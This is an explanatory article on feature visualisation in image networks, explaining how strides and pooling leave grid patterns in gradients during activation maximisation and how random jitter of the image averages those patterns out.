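# Jitter and other random transformations in neuron visualisation: why they help and what they may distort

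## Visualising a neuron by optimising an image

Neuron visualisation is a method for studying what an artificial neural network has learned to detect. A researcher takes a network trained to recognise images, picks one neuron inside it and searches for a picture that makes this neuron respond strongly. The search usually starts from random noise and changes the pixels a little at a time. The resulting picture can reveal things about what the network has learned that its accuracy figures don't show. Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015), in *Inceptionism*, generated pictures for the class "dumbbell" and got dumbbells with a weightlifter's arm attached, perhaps because the training photographs never included a dumbbell without one.

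Without further constraints, however, the search mostly yields noise. Randomly shifting, rotating or scaling the image before each step suppresses much of that noise with little extra computation. It may also change the impression the picture gives of the neuron. To judge whether it does, one needs to know how the network computes a response and how the search increases it.

### Convolution, stride and pooling on a small image

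A convolutional network processes an image with small grids of weights called filters. Take a grey image of five by five pixels, with a bright patch in its upper right corner, and a filter of three by three weights that responds to a dark area with a bright area to its right:

```
image          filter        output (stride 2)
0 0 1 1 1      -1  0  1      3  0
0 0 1 1 1      -1  0  1      1  0
0 0 1 1 1      -1  0  1
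0 0 0 0 0
0 0 0 0 0
```

The network lays the filter over the top left corner of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel beneath it and adds up the products, which gives 3. It then moves the filter and repeats the calculation. This operation is called a convolution, and the distance the filter moves each time is the stride. A stride of 1 would produce nine numbers, one for each place the filter fits, while a stride of 2 produces four. *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (Dumoulin and Visin, 2016) describes a stride of 2 as a stride of 1 followed by discarding every other output, so a stride is a form of subsampling.

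Each of the four outputs is a unit, which is one filter applied at one position. The four units together form a channel. A real layer has dozens or hundreds of filters, each producing one channel. Between layers, the network usually sets negative values to zero, an operation called ReLU.

Max pooling shrinks the output further by keeping only the largest value in each two-by-two block of units, here the 3. That pooled unit depends on all 25 pixels, which make up its receptive field. On a larger image, if the pooling window also moved in steps of 2, neighbouring pooled units would be four pixels apart in the input, because the strides multiply (2 × 2 = 4). This spacing is called the total stride.

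*Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Araujo, Norris and Sim, 2019) derives the width of the receptive field as 1 plus the sum, over all layers, of (filter width − 1) times the product of the earlier strides. For the small example, this is 1 + 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 5. Both quantities are much larger in real networks. For the final convolutional features of AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, three well-known image classifiers, the paper lists receptive fields of 195, 212 and 483 pixels, and a total stride of 32 in all three. Pixels near the centre of a receptive field have more influence than those near its edge.

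The search for a picture also needs the gradient of a unit's response with respect to the pixels, which is one number per pixel for how fast the response rises as that pixel gets brighter. The computer calculates it by working backwards through the layers, using rules given in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013). A max-pooling layer passes the gradient only to the unit that held the maximum, a ReLU passes it only where its input was positive, and a convolution spreads it over the pixels in proportion to the filter's weights. In the example, the gradient of the pooled unit is therefore −1 for the first three pixels of the left column, +1 for the first three of the third column, and zero for the other nineteen.

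### Activation maximisation and its objectives

Activation maximisation turns this gradient into a picture. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, credit the idea to Erhan, Bengio and others, whose report dates from 2009. With f(x) for the response of the chosen part of the network to an image x, the task is to find

x* = argmax [ f(x) − λR(x) ]

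where R(x) is a regulariser, a penalty that grows as the image becomes less natural, and λ sets its weight. The network's own weights stay fixed; only the image changes. Each step moves the image a small distance ε uphill:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + ε ( ∂f/∂x − λ ∂R/∂x )

with both gradients taken at the current image xₜ. Without the penalty, one such step on the five-by-five image darkens three pixels by ε and brightens three others by ε, and the response rises from 3 to 3 + 6ε. The next step does the same again, without limit. That is one practical reason for having an R at all. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, note that in networks without normalisation layers a stronger contrast raises the activations by the same amount, so they penalise large pixel values and put a hard ceiling on them as well. Simonyan and colleagues used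 the simplest version, with R(x) equal to the sum of the squared pixel values.

The objective has many local maxima, and gradient ascent finds only a nearby one. The result can depend on the starting image, the step size and the number of steps. It can also depend on the regulariser, even when several very different images would excite the unit equally well.

The researcher chooses what f(x) measures. A unit objective maximises the response of one unit at one fixed position. Lucent, a visualisation library, uses the unit at the centre of the channel by default. The image then contains a single instance of the pattern the unit responds to, and pixels outside the receptive field receive no gradient from the unit. A channel objective maximises the mean response of all units in the channel. Because every part of the image has some unit nearly centred on it, copies of the pattern fill the whole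 image, as *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* (2018) explains. A class-logit objective maximises the score that the last layer assigns to a class such as "banana".

Simonyan and colleagues optimised the logit rather than the network's final probability because a probability can also rise when the scores of competing classes fall, and optimising it gave them poor images. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, had the same experience but were less sure of the reason, since the probability may just be harder to optimise. A strong logit does not make an image specific to its target, however. Nguyen and colleagues point out that an image optimised for "hartebeest" tends to excite the "impala" output as well, because the animals look alike.

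Requiring a response to survive random shifts constrains a picture of a single unit much more than a picture of a channel. Suppose a researcher shifts a finished picture by eight pixels. Under a unit objective, the pattern moves away from the one position where the unit responds to it, and the response may collapse. Under a channel objective, other units in the same channel respond to the shifted pattern, so the mean changes little, apart from losses at the border and the effect of the pattern's new position relative to the sampling grid. A logit has no position of its own, and how much it drops depends on how tolerant of shifts the whole network is.

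### What an unconstrained run produces

Nguyen and colleagues optimised an image without a regulariser, starting from a random image and following the gradient of the "bell pepper" output of CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet. The network classified the result as a bell pepper, but to a person it looks like high-frequency noise, with colour and brightness that change sharply from one pixel to the next.

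Olah and colleagues found the same noise when they visualised neurons inside a network, and carefully tuning the step size did not remove it. They also observed that if the optimisation runs long enough, some of what the neuron really detects tends to appear, obscured by the noise. The feature and the noise both raise the activation, so unconstrained optimisation produces both.

These noise images are closely related to adversarial examples, which are images with small changes that make a network misclassify them. Both are made in almost the same way. An ascent towards another class that starts from a photograph of a school bus can produce a picture that still looks like a school bus but that the network labels "ostrich". *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) attributes the link to a mismatch in frequency: natural images contain mostly low frequencies, while networks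 also react to fine detail that people cannot make out, and nothing in f(x) keeps the search among natural images. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) report that high-frequency patterns appear less often in visualisations of networks trained to resist adversarial examples. This supports the link and suggests that the learned weights probably account for part of the noise. Olah and colleagues say they do not fully understand the noise, but they suspect that strided convolutions and pooling play an important part by imprinting a grid pattern on the gradient.

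The problem occurs with brain scans as well as photographs. *Feature visualization for convolutional neural network models trained on neuroimaging data* (2022) found that the plain method gave uninformative images of what the networks had learned, and turned to several regularisers.

### From no constraint to dataset images

Olah and colleagues arrange the remedies on a scale by how strongly they constrain the image. The weak end is the unregularised search. At the strong end, the researcher synthesises nothing and instead looks through a dataset for the photographs that excite the unit most. The three families in between are, from weakest to strongest, frequency penalties, transformation robustness and learned priors.

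Frequency penalties reduce the noise directly. The best known is total variation, which adds up the differences between each pixel and its neighbours to the right and below, and so penalises pixel-to-pixel noise much more than smooth patches. Mahendran and Vedaldi found that its standard form left isolated spikes in their reconstructions, and that a version which penalises large differences more heavily removed the spikes but blurred the image. Blurring the image slightly at every step has a similar effect. Both methods discourage real edges along with the noise, since an edge is also a sudden change between neighbouring pixels. A bilateral filter, which smooths an image but preserves its edges, reduces this problem somewhat.

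Transformation robustness favours images that still activate the neuron strongly after a slight shift, rotation or rescaling. Jitter, a random shift, is its simplest form. Unlike total variation, which is computed from the image alone, this method uses the network's response to the altered copies to determine which details survive. Olah and colleagues report that even small transformations suppress noise very effectively, especially when combined with a frequency regulariser.

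A learned prior replaces such rules of thumb with a second model trained on real images. In Nguyen and colleagues' version, a generator network turns a code of 4,096 numbers into a picture, and the search adjusts the code instead of the pixels. The pictures look far more natural, and they closely resemble the nine validation photographs that activate the same unit most strongly. That resemblance makes it hard to tell how much the generator contributes. A picture of a realistic bird may come from a unit that detects whole birds, or from a unit that detects beaks and a generator that supplies the rest of the bird.

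The scale reflects a trade-off. Almost everything in a weakly regularised picture comes from the network's gradient, so the picture avoids misleading correlations, but it may show behaviour that never occurs on real images. Strong regularisation gives realistic pictures but brings the correlations back. Dataset images are the extreme case. If the photographs that excite a unit most all show a bird on a branch, nobody can tell from them which of the two the unit responds to. Transformation robustness is in the middle of the scale, which suggests a modest risk of distortion. But Olah and colleagues ordered the scale from experience and did not measure how far each family distorts the picture of a unit.

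A clean picture can also be incomplete. A unit can respond to several different kinds of image, called facets, and one run normally shows only one of them. For a unit in GoogLeNet, Olah and colleagues got a picture that suggested the tops of dogs' heads, with eyes and downward curves. When they optimised several pictures at once and rewarded them for differing, some had no eyes and one curved upwards. The unit turned out to respond mainly to fur texture, and one of the photographs that activated it showed a spoon with a similar surface.

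Fourier parametrisation is another technique, but it does not fit neatly on the scale. It describes the image as a sum of waves of different frequencies and optimises the strengths of the waves instead of the pixels, after rescaling them so that low frequencies change more easily. The set of possible images and the objective stay the same, but the direction of steepest ascent changes, which changes the peak the search is likely to reach. High frequencies can still build up if the gradient consistently increases them. Olah and colleagues could not settle whether the method only speeds up the search or also acts as a regulariser. Most of their published pictures combine it with several random transformations, so the quality of those pictures is weak evidence for either technique alone.

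Fel and colleagues report that the combination fails on modern networks, however many transformations one adds. They averaged the frequency content of its visualisations for a vision transformer, a newer type of image network, and found far more high-frequency energy than in natural photographs. They did not see this excess in the older VGG. Their own method, MACO, holds the strength of every frequency at its average in real photographs and optimises only the phase, which determines where the waves line up. It needs only two random transformations, cropping and added noise. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, still found highly repetitive patterns in the images from MACO and from Fourier parametrisation. Their method matches the activations inside the network to those that real reference images produce, which moves it towards the strong end of the scale.

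The older techniques are still in use. Görgün and colleagues keep total variation and a penalty on large pixel values as auxiliary terms. *SALVE* (2025) combines the same two penalties with random transformations at every step. It applies them to features extracted from an image classifier by a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to break activations into simpler components.

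## How strides and pooling leave a grid in the gradient

*Feature Visualization* traces the grid pattern in the gradient to strides and pooling. When a filter moves two pixels at a time, some pixels lie under more filter positions than others. A pixel's gradient is a sum with one term for each filter position that covers it, so two pixels can receive very different gradients just because of where they are.

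### Counting the outputs that each pixel feeds

Take a single row of pixels x0, x1, x2 and so on, and a filter with three weights and a stride of 2. The first three outputs are

```
y0 = w0·x0 + w1·x1 + w2·x2
y1 = w0·x2 + w1·x3 + w2·x4
y2 = w0·x4 + w1·x5 + w2·x6
```

In a one-dimensional convolution with weights w0, w1 and w2 and a stride of 2, pixel x2 contributes to two outputs, x3 to one, and x4 to two. A channel objective weights all outputs equally, so its gradient, apart from a constant factor and the edges of the image, is w0 + w2 at every even-numbered pixel and w1 at every odd-numbered one. If all three weights are 1, the gradient alternates between 2 and 1.

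In two dimensions, the counts for the two axes multiply, so a quarter of the pixels feed four outputs, half feed two, and the remaining quarter feed one. For a filter of width k and stride s, the count per axis is k/s, rounded up for some pixels and down for others.

| Filter width, stride | Outputs fed, per axis | Outputs fed, in two dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 2 | 1 or 2 | 1, 2 or 4 |
| 7, 2 (first layer of VGG-M, a relative of AlexNet) | 3 or 4 | 9, 12 or 16 |
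| 11, 4 (first layer of AlexNet) | 2 or 3 | 4, 6 or 9 |
| 4, 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 1, 2 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |

Wider filters reduce the imbalance. At width 3, the pixel with the most terms gets four times as many as the pixel with the fewest, but at width 7 it gets less than twice as many. A filter of width 1 with stride 2 is the extreme case, since three pixels in four receive no gradient from it. ResNets contain such layers on the shortcuts that bypass a block, but the block's main branch still supplies a gradient to the skipped positions.

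The count indicates only a tendency, because the weights matter too. With weights 1, 2, 1, the gradient is even because w0 + w2 equals w1. The edge filter from the five-by-five example, with −1, 0, 1 in each row, also produces no alternation from left to right, because its two outer weights cancel where they overlap. From top to bottom, its weights are 1, 1, 1, which produce an uneven pattern.

The gradient can also be uneven when every pixel receives the same number of terms. With a filter of width 4 and stride 2, each pixel receives two terms per axis, but their weights are w0 and w2 for one pixel and w1 and w3 for its neighbour. Vision transformers cut the image into square patches and multiply each patch by the same weights. Michaeli and Soudry (2025) point out in *Alias-Free ViT* that this is a convolution whose stride equals its filter width. Each pixel then feeds only one position,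 but a pixel in the corner of a patch has different weights from one in the middle, and this difference repeats in every patch.

### The same arithmetic in image generators

*Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (Odena, Dumoulin and Olah, 2016) describes the problem in networks that generate images. Such a network often enlarges a small grid of values with a transposed convolution, which multiplies the filter by each value and adds the results to the larger image at spaced positions. Lecture slides by Batra give an example with two values a and b, a filter x, y, z and a stride of 2. The result is ax, ay, az + bx, by, bz, where the middle position receives two contributions and the others receive one. Backpropagation through a strided convolution is the same operation, with a and b as the gradients of two neighbouring outputs.

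Experiments with image generators show that the architecture alone can produce the grid pattern. Odena and colleagues tested a generative adversarial network, in which a generator learns to make images that a second network, the discriminator, cannot distinguish from real ones. With transposed convolutions in the generator's last two layers, the images had patterns that repeated every two and every four pixels. With a transposed convolution only in the last layer, the four-pixel pattern disappeared. When they replaced all the transposed convolutions with plain enlargement followed by an ordinary convolution, no pattern remained. The patterns also appeared in generators with random weights, before any training. A network could in principle learn weights that balance the overlaps, but Odena and colleagues report that networks have difficulty doing so. They also report that even generators with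 equal counts often learn filters that cause milder versions of the pattern.

One of their tests comes closer to activation maximisation, because the pattern could only have arrived through the gradient. They used a generator with no tendency towards or against checkerboards and varied the first layer of the discriminator. The generated images showed a strong two-pixel pattern when that layer had a stride of 2, and only a very mild one when it was an ordinary convolution. They also ran DeepDream, the image-exaggeration method from *Inceptionism*. Its pictures had severe artefacts when the network saw the image at one fixed position, and weaker ones when the position changed at every step. These comparisons are visual, without measurements, but the contrast is what the overlap count predicts. The article adds that some neurons get many times the gradient of their neighbours, "basically arbitrarily",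 and suggests, without investigating it, that this might also make adversarial examples worse.

### How pooling routes the gradient

Max pooling also makes the gradient uneven, because only the position with the largest value in each window receives any. That position depends on the image, so the pattern is less regular than the one from a strided convolution. Odena and colleagues noticed a disorganised high-frequency pattern alongside the checkerboard in DeepDream images, and they believe max pooling causes it.

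The five-by-five image shows how the search can get stuck with one winner. One step of size ε along the gradient changes its four outputs, before the ReLU, from 3, 0, 1 and 0 to

```
3 + 6ε     −3ε
1 + 2ε      −ε
```

The winning position's lead has grown, so it will win the next step and every step after that. If the image had started one or two pixels further to the right, another position might have led, and the pattern would have formed there instead.

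Pooling windows can also overlap. The receptive fields that Mahendran and Vedaldi list imply that AlexNet and VGG-M pool over three-by-three windows with a stride of 2. A single position can then hold the maximum in up to four windows and receive gradient from each, while its neighbour receives none.

The gaps are less stark at the level of pixels, because the maxima can fall at different positions in different channels and the convolutions below the pooling layer spread the gradient from each maximum over a neighbourhood. Average pooling with a two-by-two window avoids these gaps by giving each of the four positions a quarter of the gradient, whatever the image. But averaging over three-by-three windows with stride 2 brings back the overlap counts of 1, 2 or 4, because it is a convolution with equal weights.

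### Several layers together

Each strided layer adds unevenness at its own scale. A second layer with stride 2 has an uneven gradient at every other one of its inputs, and these inputs are already two pixels apart in the image, so its pattern repeats every four pixels. To see how the layers combine, one can count the paths from each pixel to the outputs through a stack of layers that all have filter width 3 and stride 2:

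| Strided layers | Paths from successive pixels, one axis | Repeats every | Range in two dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 1 | 2 pixels | 1 to 4 |
| 2 | 3 2 3 1 | 4 pixels | 1 to 9 |
| 3 | 4 3 5 2 5 3 4 1 | 8 pixels | 1 to 25 |

After three layers, some pixels have 25 times as many paths to the output as others. Real filters have unequal weights, some of them negative, so gradients won't follow these numbers closely. The grid's period is more predictable. Without ReLUs and max pooling, a stack of strided convolutions is equivalent to one very wide filter whose stride is the total stride, so the gradient of the whole channel repeats with exactly that period away from the borders. ReLUs and max pooling make the repetition approximate because they open and close paths depending on the image.

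Mahendran and Vedaldi give the total stride layer by layer for three networks. In AlexNet it is 4 after the first convolution and then 8, 16 and 32. In VGG-M it starts at 2 and doubles repeatedly to 32. VGG-16 reaches 32 through five max-pooling layers, and all its convolutions have a stride of 1. Gradients from the top of these networks can therefore carry patterns with periods from 2 or 4 pixels up to 32, and the coarser ones no longer look like pixel noise. Uneven overlap can't cause a grid pattern in VGG-16, because its stride-1 filters cover all interior pixels equally often and its pooling windows don't overlap. Any grid pattern in its gradients must come from max pooling's selection of the largest value in each window.

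Ordinary convolutions between the strided or pooling layers dampen the patterns somewhat. According to Odena and colleagues, a stride-1 layer can remove a pattern whose period divides the filter width and weaken other patterns whose period is shorter than that width. A three-by-three filter can therefore weaken a two-pixel pattern but cannot in general remove it.

When the objective is a single unit, the gradient starts from only one output, so no contributions overlap at the topmost strided layer. The unevenness comes from the layers below it, where many intermediate units contribute at once.

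### Aliasing in the forward direction

Strides also affect how the network responds to an image. A grid of samples can represent a wave only if there are more than two samples per period, so with a stride of 2 the wave must be longer than four pixels. Finer detail turns into false coarse detail, which is called aliasing. For example, taking every second pixel of the row 0 1 0 1 0 1 gives 0 0 0, or 1 1 1 if the row first shifts by one pixel. The fine stripes become a flat area whose brightness depends on how they align with the sampling grid.

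A filter can prevent this by removing the stripes before the subsampling. A three-weight filter responds to a pattern of +1, −1, +1 with w0 − w1 + w2, which is zero exactly when w0 + w2 equals w1. The overlap count gave the same condition for an even gradient. So a filter that aliases fine stripes in the forward pass also adds fine stripes to the gradient in the backward pass.

Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, brought this standard piece of signal processing back into image classifiers. He treats max pooling as two operations, first taking the maximum at every position and then keeping only every second result. The first operation is shift-equivariant, meaning that a shifted image gives an equally shifted output, but the second breaks this property. In his example, max pooling turns the row 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 into 0 1 0 1, but if the row is shifted by one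 pixel, the result is 1 1 1 1.

Zhang's remedy, BlurPool, adds a small blur between the two operations. With blur weights in the ratio 1, 2, 1, the two results become 0.5 1 0.5 1 and 0.75 0.75 0.75 0.75, which are much closer together. For a strided convolution, the network computes the convolution at stride 1, applies the ReLU, blurs and only then subsamples. The 1, 2, 1 weights also satisfy the condition above, as do the weights 1, 4, 6, 4, 1 of his strongest ImageNet filter (1 + 6 + 1 = 4 + 4), so a BlurPool layer distributes its gradient evenly over its inputs.

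Zhang then examined the layers of a VGG network trained on small images. Those before the first subsampling were perfectly shift-equivariant. Later layers were equivariant only to shifts by a multiple of 2 pixels, and this number doubled with each further pooling layer, to 4 and then 8. The same periods appear in the gradient.

Zhang measured the effect on the output by showing ImageNet classifiers two randomly shifted versions of the same photograph and counting how often they chose the same class. The strongest of the three blurs he tried on ImageNet raised this consistency from 78.2% to 82.5% for AlexNet, from 88.5% to 90.2% for VGG-16 and from 89.2% to 91.3% for ResNet-50. Accuracy also rose slightly, from 76.2% to 77.0% for ResNet-50. But most of the inconsistency remained. This may be partly because he did not fully correct the first strided convolution of AlexNet and ResNet-50, to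 limit computation. He also made the shifts by cropping from a larger image, so new content entered at the edge.

Training on randomly shifted images can provide some of the same benefit as the blur. On the small images, a VGG network trained without shifts was consistent in 88.1% of cases, and one trained with them in 96.6%. Adding the blur to the second network raised its consistency further, up to 98.8% with the widest filter.

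### How sensitive newer networks are

Before Zhang's work, Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, had reported that a fixed one-pixel change fooled the networks of that time in about 30% of cases. Newer networks are more stable on average. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, moved the crop window over 1,000 ImageNet photographs and compared random shifts with the worst shift an adversary could pick. The table shows how often the predicted class stayed the same, in per cent:

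| Network | 1 pixel, random | 1 pixel, worst | 9 pixels, random | 9 pixels, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 94.5 | 86.5 | 91.6 | 69.8 |
| ConvNeXt-L, a newer convolutional network | 97.9 | 94.4 | 96.3 | 85.7 |
| OpenCLIP, trained on images with captions | 94.4 | 85.4 | 90.5 | 65.3 |
| DINOv2, trained on images without labels | 97.6 | 93.5 | 95.9 | 84.2 |

Class labels miss much of the change that a shift causes inside the network. Shifman and Weiss also used each network's internal representation to find the most similar of 1,300 images of the same class. For DINOv2 and OpenCLIP, an adversarially chosen one-pixel shift changed the result for around 40% of the photographs. This matters more for visualisation than changes in the label do, since most visualisations target units inside the network. However, the test is sensitive to small changes in the representation, because many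 images of one class may be almost equally similar.

None of these shifts isolates aliasing, because each brings a new strip of pixels into view. Michaeli and Soudry avoided this by using cyclic shifts, in which pixels that leave on one side return on the other. A small vision transformer, XCiT-Nano, kept its prediction in only 83.7% of cases. Its accuracy fell from 70.4% to 50.9% when an adversary could choose the shift, up to six pixels along each axis. Their redesigned version, which filters out high frequencies before every subsampling step, kept its prediction in 99.2% of cases, and its accuracy fell only from 70.5% to 69.9%. The redesign also changed the activation functions, the normalisation and the encoding of position, so we can't attribute the whole improvement to the filtering before subsampling. It also made training slower, taking 487 hours instead of 69 for the larger XCiT-Small.

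The clearest sign of the grid comes from Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs*. They trained simple networks on handwritten digits with pooling windows of 2, 3 or 4 pixels and tested them on shifted digits. Accuracy rose and fell periodically, peaking whenever the shift was a multiple of the window size. A VGG-16 that they had modified to tolerate shifts still showed regular bands of higher loss, but these were at most about 4 percentage points for images of 128 by 128 pixels. They attribute the much larger sensitivity of the unmodified VGG-16 mainly to its fully connected layers, which have a separate weight for every position. A classifier can therefore be sensitive to shifts for reasons unrelated to aliasing.

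The effect of alignment can be modest on ordinary photographs. In *Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers*, Ercan (2026) ran DINOv3, the successor of DINOv2, with its patch grid in four positions half a patch apart, and averaged the results. On street scenes, the overlap between predicted and true regions rose from 52.9% to 53.5%, and using eight grid positions gave no further gain. Four ordinary shifts by whole pixels already reached 53.2%, so half of the improvement needed no special treatment of the grid. Matching points between images with DINOv2 improved more, from 24.4% to 28.2%.

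### How an optimiser exploits one alignment

Such averages understate how much the sampling grid matters for activation maximisation. A photograph lines up with a network's sampling grid only by chance, while an optimised image is built from the gradient of a network that samples it at fixed points. The gap between random and worst-case shifts in the table hints at the difference, although that adversary could only move the photograph, whereas an optimiser controls every pixel.

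In the row of pixels with three equal weights, the gradient of 2, 1, 2, 1 is the sum of an even part, 1.5 everywhere, and an alternating part, +0.5, −0.5, +0.5, −0.5. Adding the even part brightens the whole row, which increases the filter's response at any alignment. Adding the alternating part creates stripes. If the stripes have an amplitude of a, each output sums +a, −a, +a and rises by a at the alignment where the optimiser made them. After a shift of one pixel, each output sums −a, +a, −a and falls by a. The gradient in this linear example is the same at every step, so the stripes grow for as long as the run continues.

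The optimiser can fit an image to the sampling grid even when the objective is a whole channel. A pattern can move elsewhere in the image and still activate the channel, but all the channel's units sample the image on the same grid, so a one-pixel shift misaligns all of them at once. In a deep network, the optimiser can line up details with the grid of each strided layer and with the position of the maximum in each pooling window. At a total stride of 32, as in the last pooling layer of AlexNet or VGG-16, there are 32 × 32 = 1,024 different alignments, and a run with the image at a fixed position optimises for one of them.

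## What random shifts do to the optimisation

An optimiser can exploit a particular alignment between the image and the sampling grid only if the image stays in place. Shifting the image before every step prevents this. The DeepDream code has done so since its first release, which Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) published in *DeepDream* on 1 July 2015. Google's *deepdream* repository became read-only in December 2023, but copies of the notebook are still online, including Jovian's *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)*.

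### One step of the DeepDream code

The central function of the notebook takes a single step of gradient ascent. With the default settings, it does the following:

```
draw ox and oy from −32, −31, ..., 32
roll the image ox pixels sideways and oy pixels down
run the network forward to the chosen layer
run it backward to get the gradient g
image = image + 1.5 · g / mean(|g|)
roll the image back by the same amounts
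clip the pixels to the permitted range
```

Rolling an image shifts it cyclically. Each of the two offsets has 65 equally likely values, so there are 4,225 possible shifts. Dividing the gradient by its mean absolute value gives all steps the same average size. The default objective is half the sum of the squared activations of a whole layer. It covers many channels at once but, like a channel objective, treats all positions alike.

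The code adds the gradient while the image is still shifted, so each pixel gets the gradient that the network calculated for it. The code then rolls the image back to its original position. Any pattern that the network's sampling grid left in the gradient moves back with the image, so it lands on a different part of the image at each step.

The notebook lists jitter among a few "simple tricks" that the developers found useful, along with normalising the step and working through several image sizes. It does not explain why jitter helps.

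A later tutorial, TensorFlow's *DeepDream*, uses the same roll for another purpose. Large images need too much memory, so the code cuts them into tiles of 512 pixels and calculates a gradient for each tile separately. If the tiles were always in the same place, their seams would show in the picture. To prevent this, the code rolls the image by up to 512 pixels before each calculation and rolls the gradient back afterwards. The code also skips the last tile. In an image 845 pixels wide, it calculates a gradient for 512 columns and leaves the other 333 unchanged in that step, but the next shift brings different columns into the tile. The position of the seams and gaps, like that of the grid from strides, depends on the calculation and not on the picture.

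### The average over shifts

Mahendran and Vedaldi wrote jitter into the objective itself. In the notation used so far, their problem is to find

x* = argmax [ E f(Sτ x) − λR(x) ]

where Sτ shifts the image by τ = (τ₁, τ₂), each of the two numbers is equally likely to be 0, 1, ..., T − 1, and E is the average over all T² shifts. The penalty R applies to the unshifted image. They do not compute the average. Each step draws one new τ and follows the gradient for that shift.

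They set T to a quarter of the layer's total stride, rounded to a whole number. In AlexNet, the first convolution has a total stride of 4, so T is 1 and there is no jitter. T is 2 at the second convolution, 4 at the third to fifth, and 8 from the last pooling layer onwards. DeepDream uses a much wider range of 65 values per axis.

Their explanation is that jitter counterbalances the heavy downsampling in the early layers by interpolating between pixels during backpropagation. They report crisper images, especially in activation maximisation. Their evidence is a pair of images for AlexNet's "tree frog" output, where the one made with jitter has larger and crisper structures. This seems odd at first, because interpolation normally smooths an image.

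For inversion, the search for an image whose activations match those of a given photograph, they found it useful to switch jitter off at the end. After 300 steps with jitter, they ran 50 more without it, at a tenth of the learning rate. This slightly reduced the mismatch in the activations but made no qualitative difference to the pictures. A small reduction is to be expected, because they measured the mismatch with the image at one position, whereas the steps with jitter had minimised its average over several. They left the extra steps out of activation maximisation, because there is no photograph to match and a fixed position would only let the grid pattern build up again.

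### Rolling and cropping

The two implementations treat the borders of the image differently. DeepDream rolls the image, wrapping pixels that leave one edge around to the opposite edge. Mahendran and Vedaldi optimise a canvas that is T − 1 pixels larger than the network's input on each axis and feed the network a randomly placed crop. For an input of 227 pixels and T = 8, the canvas is 234 pixels wide.

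Cropping gives the outermost pixels fewer updates. With T = 8, the leftmost column is inside the crop for only one of the eight horizontal offsets, so on average it gets a gradient in one step out of eight, and a corner pixel does in one out of 64. The borders may therefore remain underdeveloped, and trimming them off solves the problem.

Rolling keeps every pixel, but it puts the left edge of the picture next to the right edge somewhere inside the network's input. If the two edges don't match, the input contains a line that is not part of the picture. The gradient then changes the pixels on both sides of the line, so a long run can produce an image that tiles seamlessly. In DeepDream, the line is never more than 32 pixels from the border of the input, while the larger rolls in the TensorFlow tutorial can put it anywhere. Away from the borders, rolling and cropping give the network the same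 content at the same alignments, and the following derivation applies to both.

### Which part of the gradient averages out

Let g(x) be the gradient of the response at image x. For shifts along one axis, the chain rule gives the gradient of the averaged response:

(1/T) · sum over τ of S₋τ g(Sτ x)

In words, one shifts the image, calculates the gradient, shifts the gradient back, and averages the results for all T shifts. The outcome depends on how the gradient changes when the image moves. Suppose that it consists of a pattern p that stays fixed to the network and a pattern q that moves with the image:

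g(Sτ x) = p + Sτ q

After the shift back, this becomes S₋τ p + q. Averaging leaves q unchanged but replaces p with the mean of T shifted copies of p.

The unevenness from overlapping filter positions belongs to p. For the row of pixels with three equal weights and a stride of 2, two shifts are enough to remove it:

```
no shift                   2    1    2    1    2    1
shift by 1, shift back     1    2    1    2    1    2
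average                    1.5  1.5  1.5  1.5  1.5  1.5
```

Using more shifts does not always remove more of the stripe pattern. With three equally likely shifts of 0, 1 and 2 pixels, the copies shifted by 0 and 2 coincide. The average then alternates between 1.67 and 1.33, so a third of the original pattern remains.

The same calculation works for any pattern, because every pattern is a sum of waves. Take a wave with k cycles per pixel, and average T copies, each displaced by one more pixel. The sum is a geometric series, and the average multiplies the strength of the wave by

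| sin(πTk) / (T sin(πk)) |

For a period of 2 pixels, k is 1/2, and the formula gives 0 for T = 2 and 1/3 for T = 3, as in the example. A grid with a period of s pixels contains only the frequencies 1/s, 2/s, 3/s and so on, apart from its mean. The factor is zero at all these frequencies when T is a multiple of s. Setting T equal to the stride therefore cancels the whole grid that the stride produces and leaves an even gradient. More generally, a random shift can make a signal stationary, which means that its statistics are the same at every position. Hurd (1974) studied this effect in *Stationarizing Properties of Random Shifts*.

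The table shows how much of a wave remains, in per cent, for the periods that strides of 2 produce:

| T | Period 2 | Period 4 | Period 8 | Period 16 | Period 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 71 | 92 | 98 | 100 |
| 3 | 33 | 33 | 80 | 95 | 99 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 65 | 91 | 98 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 64 | 90 |
| 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 64 |
| 32 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 65 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

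A range that is symmetric around zero, such as −32 to 32, contains an odd number of shifts, so it never exactly cancels the pattern from an even stride. With 65 shifts, 1/65 of the pattern's strength remains, which hardly matters. The TensorFlow code draws from the 1,024 values between −512 and 511, and 1,024 is a multiple of every period in the table. In two dimensions, the factors for the two axes multiply, so at T = 3 vertical stripes keep a third of their strength and a checkerboard keeps a ninth.

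By this calculation, Mahendran and Vedaldi's quarter-stride rule removes only the finer grids. At a total stride of 32, T is 8, which cancels waves with periods of 2, 4 and 8 pixels but leaves 64% of a 16-pixel wave and 90% of a 32-pixel wave. This agrees with their remark that jitter makes up for downsampling in the *early* layers.

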